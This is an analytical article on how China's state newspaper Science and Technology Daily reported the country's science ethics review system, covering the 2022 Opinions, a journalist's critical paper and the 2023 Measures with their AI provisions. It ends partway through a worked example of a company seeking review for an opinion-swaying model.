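# Science and Technology Daily on China's Science and Technology Ethics Review System

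## The newspaper and the 2022 Opinions

Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) is a Chinese state newspaper that reports on research and science policy. Since 2022, its coverage has included China's system of ethics review, in which a committee within a university, hospital, institute or company decides whether a research project may go ahead. Science and technology ethics (科技伦理) is the official Chinese term for the values and rules of conduct that researchers and developers have to follow. Three documents form the core of the review system. The Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions) set out principles and duties in March 2022. The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (the 2023 Measures), in force since 1 December 2023, set out procedures for carrying out those duties. Another set of measures from spring 2026 (the 2026 AI Measures)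 covers artificial intelligence.

### A newspaper under the science ministry

The paper first appeared on 1 January 1986 as 中国科技报 (China Science and Technology News) and was renamed Science and Technology Daily a year later. The idea came from Tong Dalin, a veteran newspaperman who was then a deputy head of the State Science and Technology Commission, the forerunner of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Lin Zixin, the first president and editor-in-chief, recalled in *愿报纸办得越来越好* (2014) that Tong had seen that the economy, culture and education had newspapers and wanted one for science. The State Council, China's cabinet, then founded it at vice-ministerial rank, a high grade for a newspaper.

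In an anniversary message, *寄语* (2016), the newspaper's management listed its intended readers as people in government, industry, universities and research, and users of technology. It also promised to rely on the state's science authorities and to serve them. The English edition, launched on 1 July 2021, is for a different readership. Its editors described its purpose in *Telling China's Sci-tech Innovation Stories with Passion and Dedication* (2026) as building mutual understanding across borders and interpreting China's "open and inclusive innovation policies". It had published 223 issues by January 2026, roughly one a week.

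*科学技术部2023年度部门预算* (2023), MOST's departmental budget for that year, lists managing the newspaper on the state's behalf (代管) as the ministry's fifteenth duty. The newspaper is not among the 24 units that the ministry funds through this budget, so it is apparently funded another way. The arrangement outlasted the ministry's reorganisation in 2023. A recruitment notice in 科普时报 (2025), a popular-science paper from the same publishing house, still describes the house as a vice-ministerial public institution managed by MOST and a central mainstream outlet for Party and state publicity about science.

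The leadership made its expectations of the paper explicit at the paper's fortieth anniversary. In a letter that Science and Technology Daily (2026) printed on the front page of its English edition, President Xi Jinping credited the staff with promoting the Party's theories, interpreting science policy, reporting achievements and popularising knowledge. In the Chinese original, he also tells them to keep to the correct political direction, a phrase missing from the English report beside it. Science Minister Yin Hejun read the letter aloud at the celebration and, according to *Celebration Held to Mark S&T Daily Milestone* (2026), urged the paper to raise public confidence in innovation.

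MOST drafted the 2022 Opinions, runs the secretariat of the national ethics committee, and manages the newspaper that explains these rules to scientists. The newspaper's reports are therefore good evidence of what officials wanted people to notice, but much weaker evidence of whether the rules work. This does not prove that the ministry shaped any particular article, and Cao Xiuying (操秀英), of the newspaper's own news department, co-wrote a critical paper on the system's weak points, *科技伦理治理的基本构成与实践思考* (2023).

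### Ethics review and the road to 2022

In an ethics review, a researcher submits a plan before the research begins, and a committee asks what harm the work could do, whether the expected benefit justifies it, whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to, and how the team will protect their privacy. For animal experiments, it also asks whether the team could use fewer animals, cause them less suffering or avoid using them at all. The committee can approve the plan, send it back for changes or refuse it. The practice developed in medicine, where the person at risk is usually a patient or volunteer whom the researcher will meet. It suits AI research less well, because the people harmed by a system may be strangers who encounter it years after the project has ended.

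Chinese hospitals had ethics committees well before 2022. The committees' weakness became widely known in November 2018, when He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Provincial investigators found that the ethics approval for the work was forged, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Chen Hua and Xie Sudan, two scholars at Southern Medical University in Guangzhou, say that such incidents, in gene editing and in AI, moved science ethics from the background to the forefront of Chinese policy.

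The institutional response began before the trial. On 24 July 2019, Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's central commission for reform that approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. Pan and Yang (2023) recount in *以科学共同体实践机制推进科技伦理治理* that the meeting called science ethics a set of values that research must observe. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, has clauses on clinical trials and on research with human genes and embryos, as Wang Xiaoli notes in *试论我国生物科技伦理治理现代化的问题和策略*. The revised Law on Progress of Science and Technology, in force since 1 January 2022, goes beyond medicine and obliges research institutes, universities and companies to take responsibility for ethics management and to review their own scientific activities.

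Between those two laws, on 28 July 2021, MOST published a draft for comment, the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021). The reform commission approved the document in December 2021, and the final version appeared in March 2022. It kept much of the draft's wording, but several changes affect what researchers must do and what they risk.

| Point | Draft of July 2021 | Opinions of March 2022 |
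|---|---|---|
| Research that needs a committee's approval | Work with high ethical risk to humans or laboratory animals | Work involving humans or laboratory animals, whatever the risk |
| High-risk projects | A public register, as an idea to explore | Compulsory registration, plus a second review by outside experts |
| Longest ban for an offender | Permanent | A limited period, for state-funded work |
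| Public participation | A duty to create mechanisms for it | Encouragement |
| Ethics teaching in relevant degrees | Compulsory | An "important part" of the degree |

The drafters gave committees more to review but softened the heaviest penalty and reduced the public's role. They also dropped "Guiding" from the title. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took this to mean the document had less authority, though the offices that issued the final text rank well above a ministry.

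### What the 2022 Opinions require

The *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022) came jointly from the Party and the government, through the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council. The state news agency Xinhua published the text on 20 March 2022. The document is a policy statement that assigns duties and directs ministries and local governments to write the detailed rules. Its opening is fairly frank about why those rules are needed, citing incomplete institutions and rules and uneven development across fields.

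Five principles come first:

- **Human wellbeing.** Research should serve economic and social progress, people's livelihoods and the environment.
- **Respect for the right to life.** Researchers should avoid physical and mental harm as far as possible, respect dignity and privacy, and guarantee participants the right to know and to choose.
- **Fairness and justice.** They should respect differences of religion and culture and prevent discrimination.
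- **Control of risk.** They should assess uncertainty objectively and prevent misuse of results.
- **Openness and transparency.** They should disclose activities that raise major or sensitive ethical issues and report on them truthfully.

The five governance requirements concern how officials and institutions should work. "Ethics first" means building ethical considerations into a project from the start. Officials and institutions must also act according to law and speed up legislation. "Agile governance" requires officials to watch for new risks and adjust the rules quickly. The system must also suit China's national conditions and be open to international cooperation. These last two requirements are slightly in tension, since one calls for a system with Chinese characteristics and the other for a part in writing global rules. The philosopher Ji Haiqing (2022), in *On the Innovation of the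 Governance over Ethics in Science and Technology*, considers the wider scope of governance the larger change. In Ji's reading, the state moves from reacting to harm towards governing the whole process from source to application, and from the professional conduct of researchers towards the ethics of the technologies they make.

Responsibility starts with the organisation doing the research, which the Chinese text calls the responsible entity (责任主体). Universities, institutes, hospitals and companies must manage ethical risk in their own projects, set up an ethics review committee "based on their actual situations", and give it the means to work independently. An organisation that lacks the conditions for its own committee must commission another organisation's committee to review any work on humans or laboratory animals.

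The Opinions require some organisations to have an ethics committee, but the English and Chinese versions differ on which ones. In CSET's translation, an organisation needs a committee if it works in an area such as life sciences, medicine or AI, or if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. The Chinese text, *关于加强科技伦理治理的意见* (2022), requires one only if both conditions are met. AGORA's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, an entry in an American database of AI policy, follows the broader reading and reports a requirement for organisations engaged in AI. A company that trains a model to forecast the weather needs a committee on the broader reading, but on the Chinese wording it needs one only if the work is ethically sensitive, and the Opinions do not define "sensitive".

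AI appears in two other places, both times alongside life science and medicine. Officials are to write ethics norms and guidelines for these fields, and to focus on them when preparing legislation during the five-year plan that ended in 2025. The Opinions contain no rules specific to AI, such as rules on training data or the release of models.

The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee guides and coordinates supervision and draws up the list of high-risk activities. MOST does its daily secretariat work. Local governments and the ministries in charge of each sector oversee the ethics committees in their own territory or field, investigate major cases, arrange the second expert review of high-risk projects, and report regularly to the national committee. The organisation where a breach occurs has the first duty to investigate it, so a university or company has to examine conduct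 that could embarrass it, with outside supervision as the check. Higher authorities investigate when the suspect is the organisation or its head.

Offenders can lose their funding, honours and professional qualifications, and the authorities can temporarily bar them from state-funded research. Party members also face Party discipline, and suspected crimes go to the courts. Large institutions soon began to write their own rules. On 12 October 2022 the Party leadership of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation, issued *中共中国科学院党组关于加强科技伦理治理的实施意见（试行）* (2022), which put an academy-wide ethics committee in charge of building the academy's ethics system.

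The Opinions include instructions for news media, which applied to Science and Technology Daily and every other Chinese outlet reporting on the document. News media are to improve their knowledge of science ethics and report on it scientifically, objectively and accurately. In the final version, the two offices added a requirement that was not in the 2021 draft: the media must avoid generalising (泛化) ethics issues. This seems to mean treating too many questions as ethical ones or exaggerating single cases into general alarm.

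### The English column of 31 March 2022

Eleven days after the Opinions came out, the English edition carried *Embedding Ethics into Sci-Tech R&D*, a column of fewer than 400 words by Li Linxu (2022). The column, which does not mention the gene-edited babies, opens by observing that ethics governance matters more as technology enters daily life. Li then quotes Albert Einstein's remark that whether science is a blessing or a curse depends on mankind, and adds that China has always attached great importance to the subject.

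Apart from Einstein, Li cites one person, a vice-minister of science and technology whom the column calls Xiang Libin. (The surname is Xiangli and the given name Bin, as Xinhua has it.) The vice-minister calls the document China's first comprehensive guideline on science ethics and says it fills gaps. Li does not say what the gaps were, although the Opinions list them in their opening paragraph. Li cites no scientist, committee member or company on the policy, so the only judgement of it comes from the ministry that drafted it.

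Li then names all five principles and touches on ethics throughout the research process, a basis in law, fit with national conditions, and international cooperation, which are all the governance requirements except agile governance. These sentences follow Xinhua's *China releases guidelines to strengthen governance over ethics in science, technology* (2022), published ten days earlier, almost word for word. Li also relays the ban on activities that endanger public security or people's health and dignity, but omits that the Opinions also ban activities that infringe participants' right to know and to choose.

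Six of the fourteen paragraphs deal with international matters. Joint projects must follow the rules of every country involved and pass ethics review in each, and Chinese authorities must double-check the review results where the ethical risk is high. The vice-minister says China is "very open and proactive" in cooperation and needs it more than ever because some of its research is entering unknown territory. Li also mentions China's part in drafting the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, both from 2021 and neither binding on Chinese laboratories.

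These are the column's only references to AI. A foreign reader would learn that China helped write international texts on AI ethics, but not that the new Chinese policy names AI as a priority field. Li also mentions ethics review only for joint international projects, whereas the Opinions require a committee's approval for all work on humans or laboratory animals, and a second expert review for high-risk work, domestic or international. The column also omits the duty to form committees, the supervising bodies and the penalties. Someone who knew the policy only from this column could think it was a set of values with a review procedure for foreign partnerships.

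Brevity explains some of this, and the ministry's influence probably explains little of it, since other state outlets gave AI more prominence in the same days. A report that the Chinese Academy of Sciences republished as *New Guideline Will Enhance Oversight of Research in Frontier Fields* (2022) names life sciences, medicine and AI in its first sentence. Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022) quotes the same vice-minister and the then minister, Wang Zhigang, and also lists AI among the key fields. It reports that experts in science, ethics and law drew up the principles after collecting opinions from many scientists. Wu's *China issues guideline to ensure use of science and technology for good purposes* (2022), in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, likewise calls the document the first of its kind at national level and includes a photograph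 of a medical robot in an AI industrial zone. The purpose of the English edition better explains Li's choices. It exists to present China to foreigners as an open partner in research, and the column takes from the Opinions mainly what suits that purpose.

The people who had to set up the committees read the Chinese daily, so Li's column cannot substitute for its reports and commentaries on the Opinions. Searches found none from March and April 2022, but this may reflect gaps in the searchable archive rather than what the paper printed.

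## A journalist's criticism of the system, 2022 to 2023

Cao Xiuying, who heads the general reporting desk in Science and Technology Daily's news department, criticised the review system in an academic journal article, *科技伦理治理的基本构成与实践思考* (2023). Cao wrote it with Wang Xing and Lyu Dong, who both work in the general office of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state funder of basic research. The article appeared in the foundation's own journal and does not represent the newspaper's editorial line. It is also partly a funder's proposal, with two foundation staff as co-authors and a suggestion for what the foundation could do in each of the five subsections on rules and teaching.

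The three authors submitted the article in October 2022, seven months after the Opinions, and finished revising it in early March 2023, the month before MOST released a draft of the 2023 Measures. At the time, the system had principles and duties but no common procedures for all fields. Officials had already acknowledged many of the problems the article describes. In March 2022 the vice-minister, Xiangli Bin, had said in a report republished by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) that ethics governance could not keep up with the rapid growth of Chinese science. The authors go further by attributing actual violations to a lack of penalties and by criticizing officials as well as researchers.

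### Dividing up the review

Cao and colleagues divide ethics governance into five parts: protecting human participants, animal welfare, protecting the environment, ethics review, and dealing with breaches. For laboratory animals, they say a committee should look at housing, food, medical care, the area where animals wait before an experiment, and the method of killing. Their environmental concerns include radiation, polluted soil and water, and loss of biodiversity.

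The review would be more or less thorough depending on the risk. The committee's chair would pick one or two members to review plans for low-risk work, while the full committee would meet to review high-risk work. This saves time, but someone has to grade the risk first. The authors do not say who would do this or by what criteria, and a mistake could leave a dangerous project with a single reviewer.

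They also want three organisations to share the work on each project:

- **The funder** reviews the grant application, the researchers' written ethics pledge and, later, whether the results meet ethical requirements.
- **The research platform**, such as a hospital or a supplier of laboratory animals, checks how the team behaves while using its facilities, animals or patients.
- **The employer** reviews whatever the other two have not.

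This differs from the 2022 Opinions, in which responsibility starts with the organisation doing the research. In the authors' plan, the employer is responsible for whatever the funder and the platform have not checked, and must therefore know exactly what they have checked. The authors call for close cooperation but propose no way of sharing records, so each of the three could assume that another had examined the difficult part.

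The foundation's own figures show how limited a funder's check can be. *2022年度医学科学部基金评审工作综述* (Fan, Huo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the foundation's medical department received 91,237 applications in 2022 and rejected 494 at the first screening. Of those, 83 lacked required documents, a category that includes recommendation letters and supervisors' consent forms as well as ethics committee certificates. This kind of screening can confirm that a certificate is in the file, but not whether the committee asked the right questions.

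The authors also want review to continue throughout a project, especially during experiments and when results are put into practical use. A later case shows why. *6岁女童死于基因治疗* (Qi Zhi, 2026) describes the death of a six-year-old girl after experimental gene editing at a Shanghai hospital. The hospital's ethics committee approved the study on 2 January 2025. On 17 February, a toxicology report found moderate to severe liver damage in all four macaques that had received the same type of delivery method. The team treated the girl on 24 March, and she died a week later. Qi asks whether the committee had any way to follow up after the warning, and whether the researchers asked it to review the study again. When the girl was treated, the 2023 Measures had been in force for more than a year, so the weakness the authors identified was evidently not just due to a lack of national rules.

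The authors promise in their abstract to propose better supervision of ethics review, but the article has no section on it. They tell committees to deal with conflicts of interest but don't discuss the most obvious one: a committee often judges projects from which its own institution hopes to gain money and prestige.

### The missing penalties

Cao and colleagues' strongest criticism is that most of China's earlier ethics norms set no penalties. They argue that the lack of defined liability for researchers who broke the norms encouraged many violations, including the creation of the gene-edited babies.

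That last step is the weakest, and its only example fits badly. The forged ethics approval suggests that He Jiankui expected a genuine review to stop him, and the court that imprisoned him applied existing criminal law. The case better supports a narrower claim, that there were too few penalties between no sanction and a prison sentence.

The journalist's better argument is that penalties also protect researchers. The journalist argues that undefined liability leaves scientists uncertain about what they may have to answer for, even though it looks like a way to free them to innovate. After a scandal followed online around the world, they could face consequences they cannot bear. A rule with a known penalty lets researchers predict what will happen. This argument does not depend on showing that the lack of penalties caused any particular violation.

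After the scandal, ministries issued trial rules on investigating research misconduct. These counted "violating research ethics norms" as misconduct, but Cao and colleagues object that nobody could tell which norms the phrase covered. In August 2022 MOST and 21 other bodies replaced it with more precise wording that covers obtaining ethics approval by deception and forging or altering approval documents. Cao and colleagues consider the new wording easier to apply but still too narrow, because it covers only researchers and only the approval stage. A committee that carelessly approves a dangerous plan would seem to fall outside it, as would a team that obtains approval honestly and then departs from its plan. The rules also rank below laws and administrative regulations, which Cao and colleagues say greatly weakens their effect.

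They first propose that employment contracts state the duty to follow ethics rules and let the employer punish breaches. They also want funders to recover or stop grants, cancel projects and restrict offenders from applying again. Employers, funders and platforms would then create a joint system of punishment. The Opinions had already provided for lost funding and temporary bans, and the 2023 Measures later listed punishable breaches, so policy on punishment moved toward these proposals. They describe the rules as a minimum standard, which institutions may exceed.

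### Late rules and little teaching

Rules usually lag behind technology, and Cao and colleagues add that understanding lags behind the rules. Officials are slow to explain what a rule means, and researchers are slow to learn it. Officials also overestimate how well researchers understand the rules, while researchers overestimate how well officials can prevent harm. When something goes wrong, neither is prepared and communication breaks down. This is the article's most direct criticism of the authorities, and it is plausible, although they give no example. They propose making rules with the future more in mind and expecting less of the people who must follow them, but they do not explain how a ministry would do either.

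The newspaper later printed a similar complaint about slow rules. On 30 November 2026 it published Liu Yin's article *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, on the founding of China's first national learned society for science ethics. Liu summarises Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who said that the field had consensus but lacked action. Jiang said that technology was still changing faster than the rules, and that ethical principles were hard to apply without concrete standards for measuring compliance. Jiang wanted markets, society and citizens to share the work of governance, with the government responsible for the most important prohibitions.

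The 2023 article's discussion of teaching relies partly on earlier research, which found that Chinese students had a shallow understanding of science ethics and that some rejected it as a restraint on science. The article reports that general courses on the subject are still rare in Chinese universities. At Leiden University in the Netherlands, by contrast, students take a compulsory course for credit and read European, Dutch and university codes of conduct. Freiburg in Germany teaches the subject mainly to biomedical students, and many North American universities have similar courses. The article also reports that Chinese textbooks mostly approach the subject through philosophy, and that few explain the law and policy scientists have to follow.

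They do not count courses or textbooks, so the size of the gap is unclear. They also blame a lack of education for two scandals, the gene-edited babies and "golden rice", a trial in which researchers fed genetically modified rice to Chinese children without properly informing their parents. Neither scandal is good evidence for this, because both lead researchers had worked in the region whose courses the authors recommend to China. He Jiankui, who edited the babies' genes, took his doctorate at Rice University in Texas, and a researcher at Tufts University in Massachusetts led the rice trial.

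Better teaching may still help the many researchers who break rules because they do not know them. The authors want training for master's and doctoral students, a shared library of teaching materials, and handbooks on ethics and research integrity. The foundation produced such a handbook, *科研诚信规范手册*, in December 2023. It mainly covers research integrity but has a section on responsibilities towards human participants.

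### Shared principles and foreign standards

Cao and colleagues claim that China's ethics principles match those accepted abroad. They say the first three principles in the Opinions correspond to beneficence, respect and justice, which they trace to the Declaration of Helsinki (the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research) and the Belmont Report (a 1979 American document on research with human participants).

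The authors list only four of the five principles, leaving out openness and transparency. In the ETO AGORA translation, *Opinion on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance*, this principle includes encouraging "reasonable participation" by stakeholders and the public. It gives outsiders the clearest role of the five and has no direct counterpart among the three Belmont principles, so leaving it out makes the two sets of principles look more alike than they are. The omission may only be a slip, since the same sentence dates the Opinions to March 2023, a year late. The 2023 Measures repeat all five principles.

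After claiming this common ground, the authors warn against treating foreign ethical standards as universal. The two positions are compatible if countries share broad principles but differ over particular rules. It is hard to decide which standards are broad principles and which are particular rules, and the authors offer two examples but no general test.

One is research on human embryos. Western taboos on it, they argue, come from a particular religious culture that China does not share. They cite the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1996 and which bars federal funding for research that harms embryos. They say it drew talent away from federal research and held back innovation, because American scientists have had to rely on some states and private funders.

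The example does show that a country can import a restriction without sharing the belief behind it. But it also shows that Americans disagreed, since some states funded work that Congress would not. China had no single American standard to copy, let alone a Western one. The complaint about innovation is a separate matter, because a rule can slow research and still be right. That complaint is also hard to reconcile with the authors' criticism of students who see ethics as a restraint on science. The cultural argument also doesn't apply to the gene-edited babies. The main concern there was the safety of children who would be born, which does not depend on any religious view of embryos.

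The other example is the legal status of animals. The authors say that animals in some Western countries have a status close to that of legal subjects, and that mistreating them can be a crime. Chinese tradition also values kindness to animals but does not treat them as subjects, and the authors do not want the law to move that way. They insist that the difference does not make either side more civilised.

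This would change little in a committee's work. The authors accept the "3Rs" (replace, reduce, refine) and the "five freedoms", such as freedom from hunger and fear. Both sets come from Britain, and a laboratory can follow them even if animals have no legal status. The law does affect the punishment for cruelty, but the authors are less keen on strong sanctions here than in their argument about missing penalties.

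Wang Fei (2023), in *德国科技伦理审查委员会的体系架构、工作机制及经验分析*, published in the same issue of the journal, is more willing to learn from abroad. Wang recommends that China follow German practice by linking ethics committees in closer joint organisations, building up committees for new technologies, and making committees more specialised. Cao and colleagues also present a foreign course, Leiden's, as an example to follow. They object mainly to foreign moral rules that they expect to obstruct Chinese research, and much less to foreign ways of organising review. The Chinese text of the Opinions is compatible with both attitudes, since it calls for a system that suits national conditions and is in line with international practice (与国际接轨).

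### In the press, and on AI

Wang Xing, one of the three authors, had already written about the subject in Science and Technology Daily. The article appeared on page 8 on 6 June 2022, under a headline about improving the foundation's ethics governance to keep basic research on the right track. Cao and colleagues cite it when suggesting that the foundation organise ethics courses at universities. Searches found neither the text of Wang's article nor any other critical article in the newspaper before October 2023, but the searchable archive has gaps, so this does not show that the newspaper avoided criticism. Li's favourable English column from March 2022 is not enough evidence to judge a year and a half of coverage.

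Caixin's *In Depth* (2023), published in July by the commercial business-news group in Beijing, opens with the gene-edited babies and the almost universal condemnation of the scientist responsible. Caixin's journalists use the scandal to explain why China built new institutions, whereas Cao and the other two authors use it to argue about penalties. These institutions included the national ethics committee, which by then had subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI. The journalists present the draft Measures of April 2023 as a further step to strengthen oversight of ethics reviews.

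Caixin's report mentions AI in its second paragraph, while Cao and colleagues mention it only in an opening list of new technologies and in the title of a study they cite. The Opinions had named AI as a priority field months before they submitted the article, so timing does not explain why they say so little about it. They say that rules should protect groups whom research and its applications may affect, which could include people harmed by an AI system. But their practical checks cover research participants, laboratory animals and the environment, so a committee using them could approve a biased hiring program without considering the job applicants it would reject.

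## The 2023 Measures and how the newspaper reported them

The 2023 Measures assigned ethics committees the checks on algorithms that Cao and colleagues had left out of their proposals. MOST released a draft on 4 April 2023 and took comments until 3 May, according to China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China* (2023). Ten bodies, including the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, issued the final version. Their notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), is dated 7 September, but MOST published it only on 8 October. Organisations then had nearly eight weeks to prepare before the Measures took effect, whereas the draft would have taken effect on the day of issue. The ministries wanted to fix unclear responsibilities, non-standard procedures and incomplete mechanisms, according to Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech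 ethics* (2023).

### Who and what the Measures cover

Article 2 requires ethics review for four kinds of work:

- research with human participants, including tests, surveys and observation, and any use of human biological samples or personal data
- research with laboratory animals
- research that involves neither directly but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development
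- other work for which laws or national rules require a review

An AI project can fall under several of these. It falls under the first if it trains a model on personal data, and under the third if it could affect public order. *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, explains that older rules on recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media) already required providers to have a system for ethics review.

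A company whose research needs an ethics review does not necessarily need its own committee. Zhong Lun tells companies in life sciences, medicine and AI in its guide that they have a legal duty to set one up, but Article 4 imposes that duty only if their research is also ethically sensitive. Both conditions come from the Chinese text of the 2022 Opinions, and neither document defines "sensitive". Lawyers at another firm, Han Kun, complained in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023) that this leaves companies unsure whether the duty applies to them, and hoped that MOST would issue guidance.

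Chongqing clarified part of this locally. Its December 2024 guideline, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作指引*, adds the management, development, supply and use of AI to the activities that need review. An AI developer there can no longer argue that its work falls outside the system, though it may still be unsure whether it needs its own committee.

Under the Measures, the Opinions' duty to commission another organisation's committee also covers researchers who have no employer, and the commission must be in writing. The English translation in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) garbles the clause on these researchers. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) note in *《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的解读与实施思考* that this extension matters to independent researchers, who previously had to attach themselves to an institution.

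### How a committee decides

A committee has at least seven members, with one chair and several deputy chairs. It must include scientists from the field, experts in subjects such as ethics and law, people of different genders, and people from outside the organisation. The Measures set no minimum number of outsiders, so a company could apparently fill six seats on a seven-member committee with its own staff. In ethnic autonomous areas, some members must know local conditions. Terms last up to five years and are renewable. The draft, available in English as AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), also listed sociology among the members' backgrounds. The final text omits it, though a committee may still appoint a sociologist.

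The researcher first assesses the project's ethical risk using a method the committee has written. If the project falls under Article 2, its leader applies for review. The application describes the plan, the likely risks and how the team would handle an emergency. It also covers funding, conflicts of interest, consent forms and the sources of any data, samples or animals, and includes a written pledge to follow ethics rules. The committee then chooses a review procedure.

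| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Agreement needed | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | By default | A meeting of at least five members, with each required background present | Two-thirds of those present | 30 days after accepting the application; extendable |
| Simplified | Minimal risk, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-up where little has changed | At least two members whom the chair picks | All of them; any doubt, refusal or disagreement sends the case to a meeting | No separate limit |
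| Emergency | Public emergencies | Members from the relevant field, or invited advisers if there are none | No separate rule | 72 hours, including any expert re-review |

The committee can approve a project, approve it with changes, require changes and another review, or reject it with reasons. An applicant who disagrees can appeal, but only to the same committee.

The voting rule is easier to meet than the one for medical research, which counts votes against the whole committee. Zhou and colleagues note that a medical committee of fifteen needs at least eight votes to approve a project, while under the 2023 Measures five of the fifteen could meet and four could approve it. They think the 2023 rule suits small or newly formed committees outside medicine, which is reasonable, but it also lets a large committee approve risky work with most of its members absent.

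Minimal risk means the ordinary risk of daily life or a health check-up. A hospital committee can use this definition to judge a blood test, but it is little help in judging a recommendation algorithm.

Article 15 is more useful for software. For projects involving data and algorithms, a committee must check that the team follows the law on data security and personal information. It must also check that the design, implementation and use of algorithms, models and systems are fair, just, transparent, reliable and controllable, and that the plans for assessing risk, responding to emergencies and protecting users are adequate. The draft applied its principles only to the development of algorithms and systems, and did not require user protection. The final text therefore extends the review to people who encounter the system after the research ends, but it sets no test for how fair or transparent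 a model must be.

### Expert re-review and the seven listed activities

Some research needs a second approval from outside experts, a step CSET translates as "expert reconsideration". After the committee gives preliminary approval, the organisation applies to the responsible provincial department or national ministry. That authority appoints a panel of at least five people, including respected scientists in the field and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. Nobody on the original committee may take part, and the experts must declare any direct interest.

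The panel examines whether the committee's opinion complies with the rules and whether the committee assessed the risks reasonably. It must consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science, which allows for arguments about national progress. The panel can only agree or disagree with the opinion, and either decision requires two-thirds of all its members. The authority usually replies within 30 days of receiving the application. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

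An annex lists seven kinds of research that need this second approval:

1. Creating new species that could greatly affect human health, values or the environment.
2. Putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and letting them develop into individuals in an animal's womb.
3. Basic research that changes the nuclear genetic material or inheritance of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or pre-implantation embryos.
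4. Clinical research on invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness.
5. Developing human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health.
6. Developing algorithmic models, applications and systems that can sway public opinion.
7. Developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The last two entries deal most directly with AI. In CSET's translation, the sixth covers systems able to "mobilize public opinion or channel social awareness". The Chinese text joins the two abilities with 和 ("and"), so read literally, it requires a system to have both. Fewer systems would then need re-review than under the English wording. Neither version sets a threshold, such as a number of users or a measured effect on opinion. A news app's recommendation system probably qualifies, but it is unclear whether a general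 chatbot does.

The seventh entry covers automated decision systems with "a high degree of autonomy". A driverless car would clearly qualify, as would software that sets drug doses without a doctor's approval. Software that only advises the doctor would probably fall outside the entry. The fifth entry could also cover AI, such as in an implant that adjusts a patient's mood, but the word "fusion" suggests a closer link between person and machine than an ordinary chatbot has.

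All seven entries were in the April draft, with almost the same wording. MOST can change the list as needed. Zhong Lun says the decision should depend on how mature and controllable the technology is, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the work is necessary. The Measures contain no such criteria.

Article 34 exempts a listed activity from expert re-review if the state already controls it, for example by requiring an official permit, and checks ethical compliance as part of that control. The committee's own review is still compulsory. Han Kun's lawyers expect the exemption to cover clinical trials and some work with human genetic resources, but they caution that its limits will become clear only in practice.

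Whether AI companies can use it is less certain. According to Zhong Lun, officials who register a company's algorithms now treat a working ethics committee as an important criterion. A company could argue that this registration already includes an ethics check. The text does not settle the point, and neither firm says that registration would be enough.

### Follow-up, registration and penalties

After approving a project, the committee must check it at least every 12 months if it is an ordinary project and at least every six if it is a listed one, and it can suspend or stop the project. The project leader must promptly report changes that may alter the risk. Under this wording, the toxicology report in the Shanghai gene-editing case should probably have gone back to the hospital's committee before the girl's treatment.

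An organisation must register a new committee on a national platform within 30 days, and a listed project within 30 days of its approval. By 31 March each year, it must also report on the committee's work and any listed projects. A user manual for the platform appeared in November 2023, shortly before the rules took effect. The Measures do not require officials to publish the entries, so the platform is more useful to regulators than to the public.

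Article 47 names five breaches by organisations and researchers:

- obtaining approval by fraud, or forging or altering approval documents
- starting listed work without both reviews
- starting other work without approval
- going beyond what the committee approved
- obstructing a review

The last of these was not in the draft. Committees and their members can also face penalties for helping with fraud, for favouritism and for neglecting their duties. This partly answers the earlier complaint that rules on misconduct covered only researchers.

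The Measures set no fines or bans of their own. Han Kun's lawyers cite other laws, chiefly Article 112 of the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. Under that article, the employer or the authorities order the offender to correct the breach. If the offender has received state funds or made illegal gains, the authorities can stop the project and take the money back. In serious cases they can publicise the breach, impose administrative penalties, and bar the offender for a time from state-funded research and from applying for research permits. The loss of state grants is a much more serious threat to a university laboratory than to an AI company with private investors.

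The Measures divide responsibility for investigations as the Opinions do, and add that the provincial science department investigates a suspect organisation that has no higher authority. Ministries may also write special rules for their own fields. Under the draft, these rules would have prevailed only if they were at least as strict as the Measures, but the final text requires only that they conform to the "spirit" of the Measures. Han Kun's lawyers see this as giving ministries more freedom. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that MIIT and nine other agencies issued rules for AI on 3 April 2026.

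### A company builds a model that could sway opinion

Suppose a company plans to build a model that chooses which posts about public affairs each user of a popular app will see and that writes comments to go with them. The company has no ethics committee, and no exemption applies.

1. The company works in AI, and a project of this kind almost certainly counts as ethically sensitive. It therefore appoints a committee of seven, with some outsiders, and registers it within 30 days.
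2. The project leader assesses the risks and applies for review. The application explains where the training data came from and what the team would do if the model spread a false rumour.
3. The committee accepts the application and decides that the model falls under the sixth entry on the list.
4. All seven members meet within the usual 30 days. They might ask whether users can tell that a machine wrote the comments, whether the ranking treats different groups fairly, and whether staff can switch the model off. Five members must vote in favour.
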